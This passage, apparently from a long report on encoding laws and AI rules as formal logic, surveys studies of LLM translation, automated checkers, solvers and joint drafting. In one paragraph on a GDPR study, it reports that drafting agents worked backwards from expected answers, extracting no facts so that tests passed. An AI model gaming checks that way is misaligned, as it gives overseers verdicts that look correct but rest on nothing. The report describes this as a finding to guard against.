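About one in eight sampled cells was wrong for some taxpayer, although Opus 5.5's repaired programs got around 98% of the cells right in the tests. Proving that a cell is right for every taxpayer requires a trustworthy formal version to compare it against, which an encoder starting from a new law doesn't have. The encoder can still compare two independent drafts, because any input where they differ reveals an error or a choice in at least one of them.

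### How fast translation has improved

Translation skill is easier to measure in mathematics, because a theorem usually has one intended meaning. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had models translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. Lean checks that a statement is well formed, or "compiles", but not that it means the same as the textbook's version. They therefore accepted a translation only if GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both rated it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. This test agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 54 of 59 sampled translations.

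In a single attempt, GPT-5.2 wrote code that compiled for 24% of the statements, and 21% passed with GPT-5.2 as the only judge. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, both released within a year of GPT-5.2, wrote code that compiled for 94% and 96% without any tools, and the same judge accepted 83% from each. The textbooks are public, so the newer models may have seen the statements in training, but that is unlikely to explain an improvement of this size.

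Mistakes by the judge explain most of the remaining gap. The judge rejected 54 translations that compiled, all by the two newer models. Zhang and colleagues had Opus 5.5, with access to Lean, and then GPT-6.1 Sol review them. The review attributed only four rejections to translation errors, 32 to mistakes by the judge, 11 to defective textbook statements and seven to one or both of the last two causes. GPT-5.2 gave two essentially identical translations scores of 10 and 2. Lean proved the two statements equivalent in nine pairs whose members GPT-5.2 had graded differently.

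The review has weaknesses. Opus 5.5 helped assess its own work, the procedure had missed about one in six errors in translations that people had labelled, and nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted. The Lean proofs, however, don't depend on any reviewer's opinion.

As translations improve, a larger share of a judge's rejections are mistaken. If a judge rejects 90% of wrong translations and 10% of correct ones, about four in five rejections are justified when 30% of the translations are wrong, but only one in twelve when 1% are. A company that uses last year's model to approve this year's drafts will therefore spend most of its review time on false alarms, and might change rules that were correct.

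Repair guided only by a compiler has the opposite weakness, because a statement can compile and still be a wrong translation. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 different combinations of tools. Access to Lean's error messages raised the share of compiling statements by 49 percentage points, but 22 of those points were statements that the judges rejected. One textbook statement says that a set of invertible matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The translation left out the word "invertible". Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the translated statement compiles but is false, since a set containing only the zero matrix meets all its conditions and does not contain the identity.

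A long repair session suggests that the draft may be wrong. Of the runs with error messages, the judges accepted 83% of those that took one or two steps but only 12% of those that took 19 to 24. The length may not cause the errors, since difficult statements need more steps, but an encoder can still use session length to decide which drafts to read first.

### What better models leave open

Better models have clearly reduced syntax errors and invented functions, and they make far fewer errors of meaning when the text has a definite meaning. The evidence that they are better at keeping atoms and cross-references consistent across a long law is weaker. None of the four older studies tested a current model, and tax forms avoid the problem because every cell has a fixed name. But *Law and Order* involves long chains of cells that depend on each other, so there is reason to expect consistency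 to improve too, at least where the text supplies the names.

Other errors come from the source text. Even a model that writes perfect logic has to deal with passages that can be read two ways, missing thresholds and unstated assumptions, like those in the contracts that Wang and colleagues studied.

Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine leading language models encode ten provisions of EU law, including the AI Act's list of banned practices in Article 5. Each model wrote a tree of yes-or-no conditions leading to one verdict. Another model matched conditions that meant the same thing, and a solver searched for combinations of facts for which two trees gave different verdicts. Even trees with mostly matching structures gave different verdicts in many cases.

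The models split evenly on whether Article 5 bans an AI system that uses biometric data to sort people by race for law enforcement. Legal commentators are also divided. The likely cause is the exemption at the end of the ban, which covers the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". The last phrase could be a separate exemption for the police or only another example of work on datasets. "Distribution" in Maine's overtime law has the same kind of ambiguity.

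Some of the other disagreements may be errors in the encodings or in the matching, whose accuracy Vernie and Grabmair could not measure. If future models all choose the same reading of Article 5, the encoder will lose a useful warning that the text supports another reading.

When the law omits a number, the practical remedy is to list every choice made in its place so that others can contest it. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) turns Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act into 43 checkable criteria for generative AI and states each threshold and substitute measure. On the two systems it covers, it reproduced the findings of a manual expert audit with about a quarter of the labour. The paper notes that its "failures" are gaps relative to one reading of the articles.

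## Reviewing and correcting the formal rule

A drafted rule that runs without errors can still misstate the law, so someone has to check it against the law before a company relies on it. In post-editing, a person corrects and approves a formal rule that a program drafted. One reading is not enough, because a wrong rule can look as tidy as a right one. The user study in *Catala* (2021), which introduced the programming language for law, asked students whether they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says. The researchers think lawyers could become confident enough to certify this with basic training in the language and familiarity with the relevant law.

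### Reviewing a draft of Article 50(1)

A reviewer does better with a series of separate checks, because each one finds a different kind of error. Suppose a model drafts the AI Act's duty to let people know that they are dealing with an AI system:

```
Inform:     InteractsWithPeople     ⇒ O PeopleInformed
Obvious:    ObviousToUser           ⇒ P ¬PeopleInformed
Crime:      AuthorisedToFightCrime  ⇒ O ¬PeopleInformed
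Reporting:  PublicCanReportCrime    ⇒ O PeopleInformed

Crime > Inform
Reporting > Crime
```

`Obvious` and `Crime` represent the article's two exceptions. `Reporting` restores the duty for crime-fighting systems that the public can use to report crimes. The syntax is correct, but the draft contains five errors.

1. Check coverage clause by clause. The reviewer marks each phrase of the article with the rule that encodes it. One phrase stays unmarked, because the exception for fighting crime applies only subject to appropriate safeguards for other people's rights. The reviewer then works in the other direction and looks for a phrase behind every rule and atom, which finds inventions. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, mention a Colorado benefits system that asked applicants for food assistance whether they were "beggars", a word that appeared in no legal text.
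2. Inspect the atoms. The reviewer asks what each atom means, whom it describes and which record makes it true. `ObviousToUser` describes the actual customer, but the article refers to a hypothetical careful person.
3. Look for contradictions and for rules that never fire. A solver can list conflicting rules without a priority, and a script can list conditions that nothing makes true. Suppose the company's records use the name `CrimeHotline`. Then nothing ever sets `PublicCanReportCrime`, the last rule never fires, and a police chatbot that takes reports from the public looks exempt.
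4. Test decided cases and edge cases. The AI Act is still too new for many court decisions, so the reviewer takes examples from official guidance and invents others, writing down each expected verdict before running the program. One edge case is an ordinary web form for reporting burglaries, where an AI sorts the reports afterwards. Nobody interacts with this AI, but `Reporting` demands a notice. The test reveals this only after somebody has corrected the name in step 3, because until then the rule never fires.
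5. Translate the formula back into prose. A person or model that hasn't seen the article describes each rule in ordinary words. `Crime` comes out as "a system authorised to fight crime must not tell people that it is an AI", whereas the article only lifts the duty to tell them. A test would find this error only if somebody thought of a police system that does inform people.
6. Record the approval. The reviewer signs with a name and date and stores the version of the law, the test results and any open choices. A later edit to the formula cancels the approval.

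The corrected version reads:

```
Inform:     InteractsWithPeople                        ⇒ O PeopleInformed
Obvious:    ObviousToCarefulPerson                     ⇒ P ¬PeopleInformed
Crime:      AuthorisedToFightCrime, SafeguardsInPlace  ⇒ P ¬PeopleInformed
Reporting:  InteractsWithPeople, PublicCanReportCrime  ⇒ O PeopleInformed

Reporting > Crime
```

This version makes the safeguards a condition of the exception, but they could also be a separate duty whose breach leaves the exception in place. The choice is still open, so the reviewer should record both readings in the ambiguity log.

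### Letting a solver find the disputed case

Tests reveal errors only in the situations tested. A rule with ten yes-or-no conditions has 1,024 possible situations. If two encodings of the rule disagree only when eight of the conditions have particular values, they disagree in four situations, and twenty tests chosen at random would miss all four about 92% of the time. People who pick tests by hand may do worse, because they tend to think of typical cases.

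A solver can search all 1,024 situations. Vernie and Grabmair explain the method with an invented rule on data retention. A company may keep personal data if it has a legal basis and no ground for deletion applies. The rule then lists two grounds, that the retention period has expired and that the person has requested erasure, without an "and" or "or" between them. Two encoders read it differently:

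```
Either ground:  Keep = LegalBasis and not (Expired or Requested)
Both grounds:   Keep = LegalBasis and not (Expired and Requested)
```

The solver takes both formulas and searches for a situation in which their answers differ. It returns one in which the company has a legal basis, the period has expired and nobody has requested erasure. The program removes any condition that doesn't affect the disagreement, excludes the resulting pattern and searches again. It finds one more pattern, in which someone requests erasure before the period has expired. The next search finds nothing, which proves that the formulas agree in all other situations.

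A language model then turns the pattern into a concrete case that a lawyer can judge without reading either formula. For example, a hospital holds a patient's treatment records on a legal basis, the retention period ended last month, and the patient hasn't asked for erasure. The lawyer decides whether the hospital may keep the records.

Vernie and Grabmair compared 304 pairs of the nine models' encodings of ten EU provisions, using only pairs that had enough conditions in common. About half of the pairs agreed in every situation, but others disagreed in many, and one pair had 58,283 patterns of disagreement. That is too many for a lawyer to read, so the program grouped the patterns by where in the formulas the disagreement starts and kept 148 cases in total for the ten provisions.

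Some of these cases reveal a plain error instead of an ambiguity. In one, a gym manager improvises a contract clause that limits the gym's liability for injuries to €500, and later can't prove that the customer negotiated it. Under EU consumer law, the lack of proof counts against the gym. The version of the rule from the model Kimi K2.5 also required the gym to have drafted the clause in advance, so it didn't cover improvised clauses.

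Comparing two encodings can't reveal a mistake that both contain. In the same example, Kimi and another model, GLM-5.1, both treated drafting in advance as part of the definition of a term that nobody negotiated, although the law gives it only as one case. The solver also compares encodings only at the level of detail they share. If one encoding distinguishes requests by email from requests by post and the other doesn't, the comparison misses any error in that distinction. Vernie and Grabmair didn't measure how faithfully the stories match the solver's patterns, so a reviewer should see the list of conditions next to the story.

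A solver shows that two readings of a rule differ, but not how often the difference changes the outcome. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) measures this for Italy's electoral law by running every admissible reading on the full results of the 2022 national election. It also cites a case from New South Wales, where the law on electronic vote counts didn't specify which transfer of votes was the "last" when several candidates won at the same count. The certified software used a defective reading, which changed the result of a council election. A company can similarly run last year's logs through encodings of both readings and count the decisions that change.

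### What people found in the GDPR rules

Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, examined which errors remain after automated checks, using the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law. For a given article, a drafting agent wrote a formal rule with conditions and exceptions, a 200-to-300-word story ending in a yes-or-no question, and a list of facts from the story. An ordinary program applied the rule to the facts and returned an answer.

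Four other agents scored each result from 0 to 100. One judged the story, one the syntax of the rule, one whether the answer followed from the rule and the facts, and one whether the rule was faithful to the article. The drafting agent received their comments and tried again until the average score exceeded 70. The average is a weak filter, because a rule that scores 100 from three agents and 0 for faithfulness to the article averages 75 and passes.

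Human annotators selected 120 high-confidence samples with little ambiguity from the 400 that passed. Six annotators with experience in AI and legal reasoning sorted these into good and bad cases, and a legal expert reviewed the results.

These numbers don't give an error rate for the agents, because the annotators chose the clearest samples and the other 280 probably contain more errors. Each annotator also judged a separate share of the 120, so nobody knows how often two of them would have agreed. This is a serious gap, since the students who searched the American health-record rules for ambiguities rarely agreed. The study is valuable for the particular errors that people found in rules that had passed all the automated checks.

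The clearest one concerns SteelForm, an invented manufacturer that introduces health checks for its machine operators. An outside medical provider carries them out and decides whether each operator is fit to work. SteelForm's personnel department then asks for the underlying data too, including anxiety scores and medication. The GDPR generally forbids the use of health data, but Article 9(2)(h) makes an exception for occupational medicine by or under the responsibility of health professionals. The agents' rule asked only once, for the whole programme, whether this exception applied. In simplified form:

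```
Draft:      OccupationalMedicine          ⇒ UseAllowed

Corrected:  ProviderOccupationalMedicine  ⇒ ProviderUseAllowed
            EmployerOccupationalMedicine  ⇒ EmployerUseAllowed
```

The provider's work satisfied the condition, so the program also allowed the personnel department to store and use the medical details. This is wrong, because planning shifts isn't medicine and each organisation needs its own legal ground. A solver won't detect the error, because the draft is consistent and has no missing priority. A reviewer can find it by asking whose activity each atom describes, or by testing the rule on the same data held by a different company.

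Another error involved the right to take one's data to a competitor. In one story, a fitness app refuses such a request, and the rule correctly concluded that the customer still has the right. In a similar story, the rule wrongly made proof of identity a condition of the right. A company may check someone's identity before releasing data, but the program concluded that the right didn't exist until the check was finished.

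Sometimes a correct rule was applied to the wrong facts. In one case, the question was whether a company could start ticking its advertising consent box in advance, which the GDPR doesn't allow. The agent listed the facts of the old design, in which customers ticked the box themselves, so even a correct rule could approve the illegal change.

Agents also worked backwards from the expected answer. When the answer should have been "no", the agent that extracted the facts sometimes extracted none, so the rule had nothing to apply to. The verdict was still correct, so a test would pass. To catch this, a reviewer needs the program to show which rule and which facts produced each verdict.

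Nguyen and colleagues found that the agents did well when a right or duty depends on a short list of explicit conditions, but did badly with narrow exceptions, breaches that involve failing to act, and rights that cannot be balanced against other interests.

### How long it takes and who can do it

Cristani and colleagues measured how long it takes to encode legal texts by hand. They gave 30 people, 23 of them lawyers, a workshop on defeasible deontic logic and a trial task, which only 14 completed accurately. Those 14 then encoded seven Italian legal texts of 673 to 2,344 characters. They took about four seconds per character, or two hours for a page of 1,800 characters, which is close to the four or five pages a day that Horner and colleagues reported for experienced encoders. The fastest needed 54 minutes a page. Cristani and colleagues report 3 hours 57 minutes for the slowest, but their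 figure of 5.91 seconds per character gives 2 hours 57 minutes. People who rated their own legal expertise higher were only slightly faster.

Testing then showed an error rate of 6%, and the corrections added little time. The rate would probably be higher in real projects, because here the same people had encoded both the rules and the test scenarios. Cristani and colleagues expect more errors when different people do the two jobs. A company should still use different people, since the extra errors would be misunderstandings that otherwise go unnoticed.

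Cristani and colleagues also estimated the work for the whole Italian Criminal Code, which has about 436,000 characters.

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Encode the code | 485 |
| Find suitable cases for testing | 485 |
| Encode those cases | 1,455 |
| Run the tests | 388 |
| Total | 2,813 |

This rough projection from seven short texts leaves out the time for settling disagreements between encoders, but it suggests that writing the rules is only about a sixth of the work. Language models can now draft both the rules and the test cases, but a person still has to decide the right verdict in each case.

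It also matters who reviews the rule. Witt and colleagues call for technical validation, which checks that code follows the conventions of its language, as well as legal alignment. They argue that a team needs at least a specialist in the area of law, someone skilled in interpreting statutes, and a programmer. Burdon and co-authors (2024) add that people with a computational, legal or regulatory mindset make different choices when they encode the same text.

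Pairing a lawyer with a programmer doesn't guarantee a good result, however. Escher and colleagues had 15 teams turn an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code into software that tells members of the public how the law applies to them. The excerpt contained clear rules and passages that call for judgement. Five teams had one computer scientist, four had two, and six had a computer scientist and an advanced law student.

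Most of the tools gave incorrect legal advice, and they tended to present the law as stricter than it is. Even the teams with a law student typically made these errors. None of the participants recognised the errors in their own tools, and the computer scientists in particular trusted their tools too much. Escher and colleagues argue that this happened because computer scientists learn to follow a fixed set of rules, lawyers learn to weigh circumstances and consequences, and the teams had no method for combining the two ways of reasoning.

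The participants were students who worked on one statute for a short time, so experienced teams may do better. But Escher and colleagues point out that companies and agencies often build such software under similar conditions, with tight deadlines and staff who haven't trained in both fields. The study also supports having someone outside the team review the result. The solver's stories could help with this, because a lawyer and a programmer can discuss whether a hospital may keep a file even if neither understands the other's usual documents.

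### Robodebt

Australia's robodebt scheme shows what a legal error can cost when software repeats it. The government's welfare agency used an automated system to match tax and benefit records and demand money from people who seemed to have received too much. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the system often took the year's income and spread it evenly:

```
FortnightIncome = AnnualIncome / 26
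```

Suppose someone earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. The formula assigns $500 to every fortnight, so this person seems to have hidden $500 each time they claimed. The formula gives the right answer for someone with a steady wage, but a single test with an irregular income would have exposed the problem.

According to Witt and colleagues, the errors led to hundreds of thousands of government claims for debts that people didn't owe, and to a class action settlement worth more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars. The judge called the scheme "a shameful chapter".

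A better test might not have prevented the errors. Witt and colleagues describe them as inadvertent, but Escher and colleagues cite later assessments that blame the designers' wish to be tough on welfare and save money. They also report that the designers could have used standards that lawyers and state officials had presented. If so, the project went ahead even though people knew of a better rule. A reviewer therefore needs the power to stop a release as well as the skill to find errors.

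### Can software replace the reviewer?

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that human verification remains essential. Two checkers from 2026 are a good test of that claim because they look for unfaithful formulas without human help.

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) automates the translation back into prose. One model describes the formal artifact in plain English without access to the original requirement. A second model, without access to the formula, compares this description with the requirement. One example requirement is to remove the first element of a list. The first model describes the formal contract as keeping everything except the last element, and the second model flags the mismatch.

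The benchmark contains 3,234 pairs, each made up of a requirement and a formal version written in a proof language (Lean, Isabelle or Rocq) or the programming language Dafny. Some of the formal versions contain planted errors. About a third of all pairs contain harmless rewrites, so a model can't score well just by detecting edits. The score is the average of the percentage of faithful versions the model accepts and the percentage of unfaithful ones it rejects.

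| Checker | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

When Amster and colleagues showed the first model the requirement, the share of errors that claimcheck caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points, probably because the requirement influenced the model's description. Human reviewers may well be influenced in the same way, so someone who hasn't read the law should translate the formal rule back into prose.

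The advantage of the two-step method shrinks as models improve. Gemini 3.7 Flash already scored between 91.4 and 94.8 when shown both texts at once. A variant of claimcheck scored within a point of the same model with the list.

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) tested a longer method on 227 rules from the Texas transportation and wildlife codes. A model encodes each rule as a formula, translates the formula back into English, and encodes that English as a second formula. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, a model identifies which of the three steps went wrong and repairs it.

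Before any repair, between 45% and 67% of the rules passed, depending on the model and the code. With repairs, the best combination of models reached 91% for traffic and 95% for wildlife. But a company would use the first formula, and a repair doesn't always improve it. On the traffic rules, Claude attributed the failure to one of the two later steps in about three quarters of its diagnoses. Correcting those steps can turn a failure into a pass without changing the first formula.

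One of the researchers judged 25 of the first formulas without knowing the solver's verdicts. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful and one had a minor error. Of the 11 that had failed, eight were faithful and three had minor errors. The check therefore flagged three of the four formulas with errors, along with eight of the 21 faithful ones. The sample is tiny, but the check is useful for deciding which formulas to read first.

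The method can also pass a rule that is missing a condition. If the first formula leaves the condition out, so do its English translation and the second formula, and the two formulas match. Amrollahi and colleagues tell users to have a qualified expert review any formula before using it in a safety-critical system, even if it passed. They also encoded each rule separately, so an error in a cross-reference to another section could go unnoticed.

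Together, the two studies weaken the claim that people must read every formula. Suppose a company has 1,000 formulas and 50 are wrong. At claimcheck's rates for Dafny, the checker would flag about 47 of the wrong formulas and 79 of the correct ones. Reviewers would read 126 formulas instead of 1,000, and about three wrong ones would go unreviewed. That may be a reasonable tradeoff for low-risk rules.

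These rates may not carry over to law. Amster and colleagues tested short program contracts and mathematical statements, and simple editing rules had created most of the errors. In the Isabelle tests, 92% of the faulty versions stated the opposite of the original. An error that wrongly extends a medical provider's exception to an employer is much harder to notice, and neither study tested errors of that type separately. Until a study does, it is sensible to use both checkers to decide which rules to review first, and to have a person read every rule whose failure would do serious harm.

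### Finding an error and choosing a reading

Better checkers can take over more of the search for errors, but some disagreements aren't errors. The rule that let a personnel department use medical data conflicts with any reasonable reading of the GDPR, so a person or a program can report it. When four models classify a police system as banned under the AI Act and four classify it as allowed, both readings have support. A checker can report the split, but there is no correct answer for it to find.

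Courts have final authority over what legislation means, but *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) points out that they interpret a provision authoritatively only when a dispute comes before them, and only as far as the case requires. Most provisions therefore have no authoritative interpretation to compare a formula with. A company can still choose an interpretation and act on it, provided that the person who chooses has the authority to accept the risk.

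Company policies raise the same issue. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent that fails to follow the written policy from one that follows it exactly and still does the wrong thing because the policy is flawed. Its examples come from a customer-service benchmark whose expected answers sometimes contradict its written policies. For instance, an airline's policy promises insured customers a full refund if they cancel for health or weather reasons, but the expected answer also refunds customers who changed their plans.

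Choi and colleagues treat the expected answers as what the airline wants and the policy as badly written. Other developers have corrected the expected answers to match the policy. Nothing in the benchmark shows which is right, because only the airline could say what it wants.

PolicyBank lets the agent keep notes on how to interpret each rule and revise them when a trusted developer corrects its behaviour in test runs. On the flawed policies, earlier memory methods, which assume that the text is correct, had almost no success, while PolicyBank closed up to 82% of the gap between the agent and a human reference. This is a practical way to find missing exceptions, but it also lets the developer change a policy, possibly without its owner's knowledge. For example, a tester who tells the agent to refund someone who changed their plans has changed the airline's refund policy. The owner should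 approve each correction before the agent applies it to real customers.

### When the law changes

An approval covers only one version of the law. When the text changes, the encoder has to identify every rule the amendment affects, and the solver can help with this too. Vernie and Grabmair suggest comparing a statute before and after an amendment to find unintended consequences.

Maine's overtime exemption is a good example. Leaving out the undisputed activities, the encodings before and after the amendment are:

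```
Court's reading:  PacksForShipment or PacksForDistribution  ⇒ Exempt
Current text:     PacksForShipment or Distributes           ⇒ Exempt
```

The solver would return two patterns. Drivers who deliver food without packing it are now exempt, as the legislature evidently wanted. But workers who only pack food for the company's own delivery vans were exempt before and now may not be, depending on whether "shipment" includes delivery by the company itself, which the dairy and its drivers disputed in court. The legislature may not have intended this second change, and payroll staff could easily overlook it because attention was on the drivers.

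A reviewer should link each difference to a phrase in the amendment. If no phrase explains a difference, the encoder has made a mistake or changed something that should have stayed the same. The old test cases are useful here, because most of their verdicts should not change. When a verdict does change, the reviewer dates the old and new versions, as the encoder does with the rules. The work of finding and encoding test cases is therefore useful again with each amendment.

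A formal rule also needs a new review when a court decision or new guidance settles an entry in the log of ambiguities, or when a software update changes what a log field means although the law is the same. An encoder can limit the work by storing a graph of which rules depend on which atoms. Cristani and colleagues note that such a graph makes it easier to isolate the rules that somebody needs. If the definition of "provider" changes, for example, the program can list the rules that use it and cancel only their approvals.

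## Writing new AI rules so that they can be checked

People writing a new rule can reword a sentence that has two readings, whereas someone encoding a finished law has to choose one reading and may wait years for a court to confirm it. In joint drafting, they write the prose and the formal version together and use each to correct the other. A company can do this with its policy for AI agents at any time, because it controls both texts. Governments have mostly practised this on laws that already existed.

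### Three weeks in New Zealand

In early 2018, civil servants from New Zealand's tax and business departments, a drafter from the office that writes the country's statutes, and a software developer tried the method on two old Acts. The New Zealand Government's *Better Rules for Government Discovery Report* (2018) describes how they worked:

1. Draw a concept model, a chart of the things the law mentions, such as "ratepayer" and "property", and how they relate.
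2. Draw a decision model, which lists the questions the law must answer and the facts needed for each.
3. Where the order matters, add a flow model that shows when to ask for each fact.
4. Write the legal text, a version in structured English and the program side by side from these models.
5. Try out scenarios and revise the models.

The first steps exposed problems that no encoder could have fixed. The Holidays Act gives employees four weeks of paid leave a year, but a "week" is hard to measure for someone with irregular shifts, so payroll software can't calculate how much leave that person has used. The Rates Rebate Act, which lowers property taxes for people on low incomes, combines the eligibility test with the calculation of the amount. As a result, every ratepayer is eligible, but most are entitled to nothing. The team wrote separate rules for eligibility and amount.

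The team concluded that it is hard to produce machine-checkable rules from a law whose authors didn't plan for them, and that writing the versions together had eliminated translation errors. Its own published example contradicts the second claim. The formula for the subsidy, which the team had simplified for the exercise, looks like this in the two versions, with shortened names:

```
Prose:  income - base / dependants × 10% × rates
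Code:   (income - base) / (dependants × 10% × rates)
```

For a household with an income of $25,000, two dependants and $2,000 in rates, where the base is $15,000, the prose gives a subsidy of $1 million if the reader does the subtraction first, while the code gives $25. The code also counts a household without dependants as having one, to avoid dividing by zero, but the prose has no such rule. The formula is simplified, so the absurd amounts don't matter, but the mismatch does. Two versions can differ even when the same people write them together, so somebody has to run the same cases through both. Here, testing this one household would have been enough to reveal the mismatch.

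New Zealand repeated the exercise in 2019 with its accident compensation law. Service Innovation Lab's *ACC Better Rules Collaboration* (2019) describes a team from several agencies that worked on it in half-days over six weeks. Service Innovation Lab's *Legislation as Code* reports that the compensation agency found the approach valuable. NZ Digital Government's *What is Better Rules* (2020) also describes a pilot by Wellington's city council for its new district plan. These accounts mostly give the participants' own impressions, and the claim that joint drafting saves time rests on their judgement, not on a comparison with ordinary drafting.

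### Half a page of Canadian law

A Canadian trial shows which questions the drafters of a finished law left unanswered. In *Rules as Code vs. ChatGPT*, Perron and Logie (2024) encoded the definition of "navigable water" in the Canadian Navigable Waters Act using Blawx, a tool that lets lawyers build formal rules from on-screen blocks. The definition and its related rules fill about half a page.

One clause states "for greater certainty" that the definition does not include artificial irrigation channels. Canadian drafters normally use that phrase for a clarification that changes nothing. But a parliamentary committee had added this clause to the bill, and Perron and Logie thought it worked as a real exception. Their first version excluded every such channel. A government drafter who knew the Act then pointed out that some channels are as large and usable as ordinary navigable waters and might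 count. Simplified, the correction was:

```
First:    IrrigationChannel                      ⇒ ¬NavigableWater
Revised:  IrrigationChannel, ¬LikeNavigableWater ⇒ ¬NavigableWater
```

The second condition isn't in the clause, and another lawyer could defend the first version. Perron and Logie accept that further research might change their version. The committee members could have settled the point in one sentence if they had seen both versions and been asked about a boat on a wide irrigation canal. Joint drafting also has to continue after a bill reaches parliament, because each amendment needs its own formal version.

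Blawx can also work backwards from a conclusion. When Perron and Logie left all the facts open, it listed twelve ways a body of water could be navigable and sixteen ways in which nothing would establish that it is. A committee could check such a list for unintended cases before voting on an amendment.

### Denmark and the price of simple rules

Denmark has made ease of automation an aim of its lawmaking. Diver's *The impact of code-driven legal technologies* quotes a description of the Danish approach, under which legislation should use simple rules and unambiguous terms whenever possible. Officials then need less discretion, and computers can process more cases. The New Zealand team argued instead that a rule can have many conditions if this makes it fairer, since a machine can handle them as long as the data exist.

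Removing discretion can hurt people whose circumstances the rule doesn't anticipate. Diver cites a study in which the Child Poverty Action Group, a British charity, examined the digital system for Universal Credit, the UK's main welfare benefit. The system departed from the legislation in places and left staff no room for workarounds, such as accepting a claim early when fairness called for it. The charity thought better design could have avoided some of this.

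### Rewriting a vague duty

Suppose a draft code of practice for employers contains this sentence: "Errors made by AI recruitment tools should be corrected promptly unless this is impracticable." Six drafting choices would make the sentence easier to check.

**A rule needs to name who must act.** The sentence doesn't specify whether the employer or the tool's developer has to correct the error. "Should" also leaves unclear whether the correction is required or only advised.

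Each sentence of a rule should contain only one duty. "Corrected", for example, could mean checking the rejection, telling the applicant or reconsidering the application. In *Representing legislative Rules as Code*, Mowbray, Chung and Greenleaf (2021) go further and propose writing statutes whose legal text is also a computer program. Each clause contains one statement, and fixed connectors such as "and:" and "if:" join the statements. They rewrote New South Wales's Hairdressers Act in this style, and their software can run the rewritten version.

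However, splitting a sentence can change its meaning. One of their examples is an Australian provision that lets an authorised civilian use a false identity in accordance with "any direction" from a supervisor. Their version requires the use to be "at the direction" of the supervisor. A civilian whose supervisor has given no directions complies with the first wording but not the second.

Drafters should state the default and list the exceptions they can foresee, because "impracticable" covers an unknown number of cases. The New Zealand Government team advises putting uncertain conditions as late as possible in the decision, so that they don't make the earlier, certain ones uncertain. It also advises keeping duties out of definitions.

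**Give the clock a start.** "Promptly" has neither a start nor an end.

**State the evidence.** An auditor needs to know which records the employer must keep.

**Name who decides the vague terms.** Somebody has to judge whether a rejection was an error, and the rule can settle who that is.

A rewritten version could read:

1. If an applicant objects to a rejection by the tool, the employer must decide whether the rejection was a mistake.
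2. The employer must send the applicant this decision within ten working days after the day the objection arrives.
3. If the rejection was a mistake, the employer must reconsider the application.
4. Sentence 3 does not apply if the employer filled the post before the objection arrived.
5. A reviewer, whom the employer has named in advance, judges whether the rejection was a mistake and records the reasons.
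6. The employer must keep the objection, the decision and the dates of both for two years.

The drafters write the central rules formally at the same time:

```
Decide:      always (ObjectionArrives → within 10 working days DecisionSent)
Reconsider:  Mistake                         ⇒ O Reconsidered
Filled:      Mistake, FilledBeforeObjection  ⇒ P ¬Reconsidered
```

The formal version shows that sentence 3 has no deadline, so nobody could use a log to prove that an employer broke it. A test case shows a second gap. Suppose the employer fills the post on day 3 and discovers the mistake on day 8. Sentence 3 still requires it to reconsider the application, but there is no job left to offer. The drafters have to decide whether an objection should keep the post open, because otherwise anyone encoding the finished code of practice would have to guess.

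Under the new version, two auditors with the same two dates will reach the same verdict on the deadline, and an applicant who disagrees about the mistake knows whose reasons to challenge.

The new rule also loses some of what the old sentence covered. If the tool rejects everyone over fifty and nobody learns why, nobody objects, so the employer has no duty to act, though the old sentence required a correction. An employer that could answer in a day may now take ten. If a cyberattack keeps an employer from reading its mail for a month, the employer breaks the new rule, though the word "impracticable" in the old one would probably have excused it.

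Drafters can avoid most of the first two losses by keeping a general duty, "The employer must correct the tool's mistakes promptly", and presenting the six sentences as the minimum. A program can then check the minimum but not the general duty, as with the AI Act's two-week limit for notices. Employers get less certainty this way, and a person still has to look for mistakes that nobody objected to.

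### Rules written for AI models

Companies also write rules in ordinary language for the models themselves. In one training method, a model judges which answers follow a list of principles, often called a constitution. Developers then train a model on those judgements, so an ambiguous principle makes the training inconsistent.

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) measured how consistently AI models judge compliance with rules. They took 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude in 2023 and turned each into a rule of the form "Your response must...". Five open models judged whether answers from real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The share was above 85% for two rules, one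 of which requires the answer to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

He and his colleagues tried two remedies and measured the remaining disagreement as entropy. For yes-or-no verdicts, entropy is 0 when all interpreters agree and 1 when they split evenly. If one interpreter in twelve dissents, it is about 0.41.

The first remedy is to keep the rule and instruct every judge to read it the same way. The researchers wrote twelve such instructions based on how lawyers read statutes. One is to read the rule narrowly, by its words, another is to read it broadly, by its purpose, and the other ten come from more specific canons. They tested these on the five rules on which the judges had disagreed most. Disagreement was highest or nearly highest when the judges had no instruction. Many of the instructions helped with the rule against unsupported assumptions about the user, but only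 a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit. The choice of rules somewhat biases the test towards finding that instructions help, because these rules had the most disagreement without instructions.

The second remedy is to rewrite the rule. One model simulated twelve interpreters by reading each rule under all twelve instructions. A smaller model proposed new wordings, and the researchers kept those that reduced disagreement. They tested these wordings on 5,000 conversations they had not used for the rewriting. The table shows the five rules in shortened form.

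| Original rule | Revised rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
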